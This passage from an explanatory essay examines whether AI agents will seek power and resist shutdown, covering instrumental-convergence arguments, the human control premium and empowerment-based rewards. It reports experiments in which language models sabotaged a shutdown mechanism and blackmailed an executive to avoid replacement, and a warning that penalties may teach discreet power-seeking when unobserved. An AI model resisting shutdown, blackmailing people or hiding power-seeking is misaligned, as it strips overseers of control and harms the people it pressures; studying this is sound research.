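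Most real options close off some possibilities and open others, so it may be impossible to rank them by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option to rule it out, while an agent that likes only one should take the second, which gives it a ½ chance of that outcome instead of ⅓, so no single ranking by power can predict both choices.

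This problem largely disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would make almost any goal easier to achieve, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless gaining it requires large sacrifices or they already expect to do well without it. If future agents instead face many rivals of similar strength, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

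Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for many goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and fairness. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states seek power but do not destroy every competitor.

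Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up research. This shows a model can recognise why a bad plan is wrong, but the answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do if a harmful action helped it finish a real task.

### How far does the human example carry over?

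The human control premium is small, which counts against drawing a strong conclusion from evolution. In the best-controlled experiment, people gave up only 4% to 5% of a decision's value to choose for themselves, and many people willingly delegate difficult decisions. If training gave an agent a similarly weak preference for control, most other goals could outweigh it. The preference could still matter if the agent could gain a great deal of control while giving up almost nothing.

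People also have only a few decades to use any power they gain. Software can run indefinitely and copy itself, so it may have more reason to gather resources for the distant future. But many AI systems work on tasks that take minutes or hours. If training rewards only success at the task, keeping control after the task ends brings no extra reward.

Living in groups pushed human motives both toward and away from seeking power, because status brought advantages but others could punish or abandon someone who tried to dominate them. Developers can also penalise power-seeking in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that, because power often leads to results that earn rewards, these penalties could teach an agent to seek power discreetly or when nobody is watching.

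If developers give an agent a bonus for empowerment, the comparison with evolution isn't needed to explain why it would seek control. Ji and colleagues trained agents this way. Their results show that training can produce control-seeking when control is rewarded, but they are not evidence that other rewards would produce it.

### Does control over events lead to power over people?

An agent can gain options without taking any from other people. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But when people want different things and will not give way, one person has the power to get a result only if the others cannot prevent it.

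The human evidence gives little support for the last step of the argument, since experiments found little sign that people pay for power over others. The theorems do not establish this step either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say that researchers do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

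Shutdown is the clearest case in which the two kinds of power conflict. An agent that stops a person from switching it off keeps its own options by taking control away from that person. It can have a reason to do this without wanting to dominate anyone.

### What do trained models do?

Early evidence came from text-based adventure games. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Gaining power often helps a player score in such games, so the result does not show that the models sought power for its own sake.

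In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether language models would allow a shutdown. The models worked through simple maths problems on a computer and were warned that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could continue, even when instructed not to interfere with it. The sabotage rate reached 97% in some versions of the test, but it depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

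Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this behaviour in the same year. The models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when told that allowing it was more important than finishing the problems. This suggests that those models had resisted in order to finish the task, or had misunderstood which instruction took priority. If they had strongly preferred to stay in control, they should have kept resisting after the clearer instruction.

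In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, language models acted as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Some blackmailed the executive to prevent this, even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, which makes their behavior harder to explain by the task alone. These models may have valued their own survival to some degree. They may also have imitated stories about AI in the human writing they learned from. The scenario gave them few other ways to avoid replacement.

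None of these experiments measures a control premium. To measure one, researchers could give an agent a task it can complete with certainty, then offer it extra permissions that are useless for the task and would slightly reduce its reward if it accepted them. They could also offer to shut it down after it finished, when it had no later task to protect. An agent that valued control only as a means should refuse the permissions and accept the shutdown.

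### Rewarding an agent for a person's control

Some researchers have tried to make agents helpful by rewarding them for increasing a person's empowerment instead of their own. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that maximised a human's empowerment behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it became adversaries. In one of these experiments, in 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues used the idea in an assistant that helped people land a simulated spacecraft.

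Rewarding an agent for increasing a person's empowerment is attractive because the agent does not need to know what the person wants. If it opens a locked door, the person can go through or stay. Preventing the person from switching the agent off would usually reduce their empowerment, so the reward also gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown.

However, people often want to choose one option and give up the others. An assistant that only keeps a person's options open might put out tea, coffee and juice but never pour any of them, because pouring one leaves fewer possibilities. It might also discourage someone from selling a house or making a binding promise, interfering with the control they have now to protect their future control.

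The formula also counts options that nobody wants, including reliable ways for people to hurt themselves. An agent would score higher by giving someone a dial with 1,000 positions than a choice between two medical treatments. It would also have no reason to respect a person's wish to let someone else decide, unless the person could easily take the decision back.

When an agent assists more than one person, it has to decide whose empowerment counts. If two people share a lamp with four colours and one remote control, the person holding the remote has 2 bits of empowerment over the colour and the other has none. Adding up their empowerment would not determine who should get the remote, because the total is 2 bits either way. In simulations published in 2025, Claire Yang and colleagues found that an assistant rewarded for one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence.

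Designers could instead use Turner and colleagues' measure, rewarding the agent for how well a person could achieve a range of goals. They could give more weight to goals the person is likely to have, so that a choice of treatments counts for more than a choice of dial positions. But the agent would then need a good idea of what the person wants, and rewarding empowerment was supposed to make that unnecessary.
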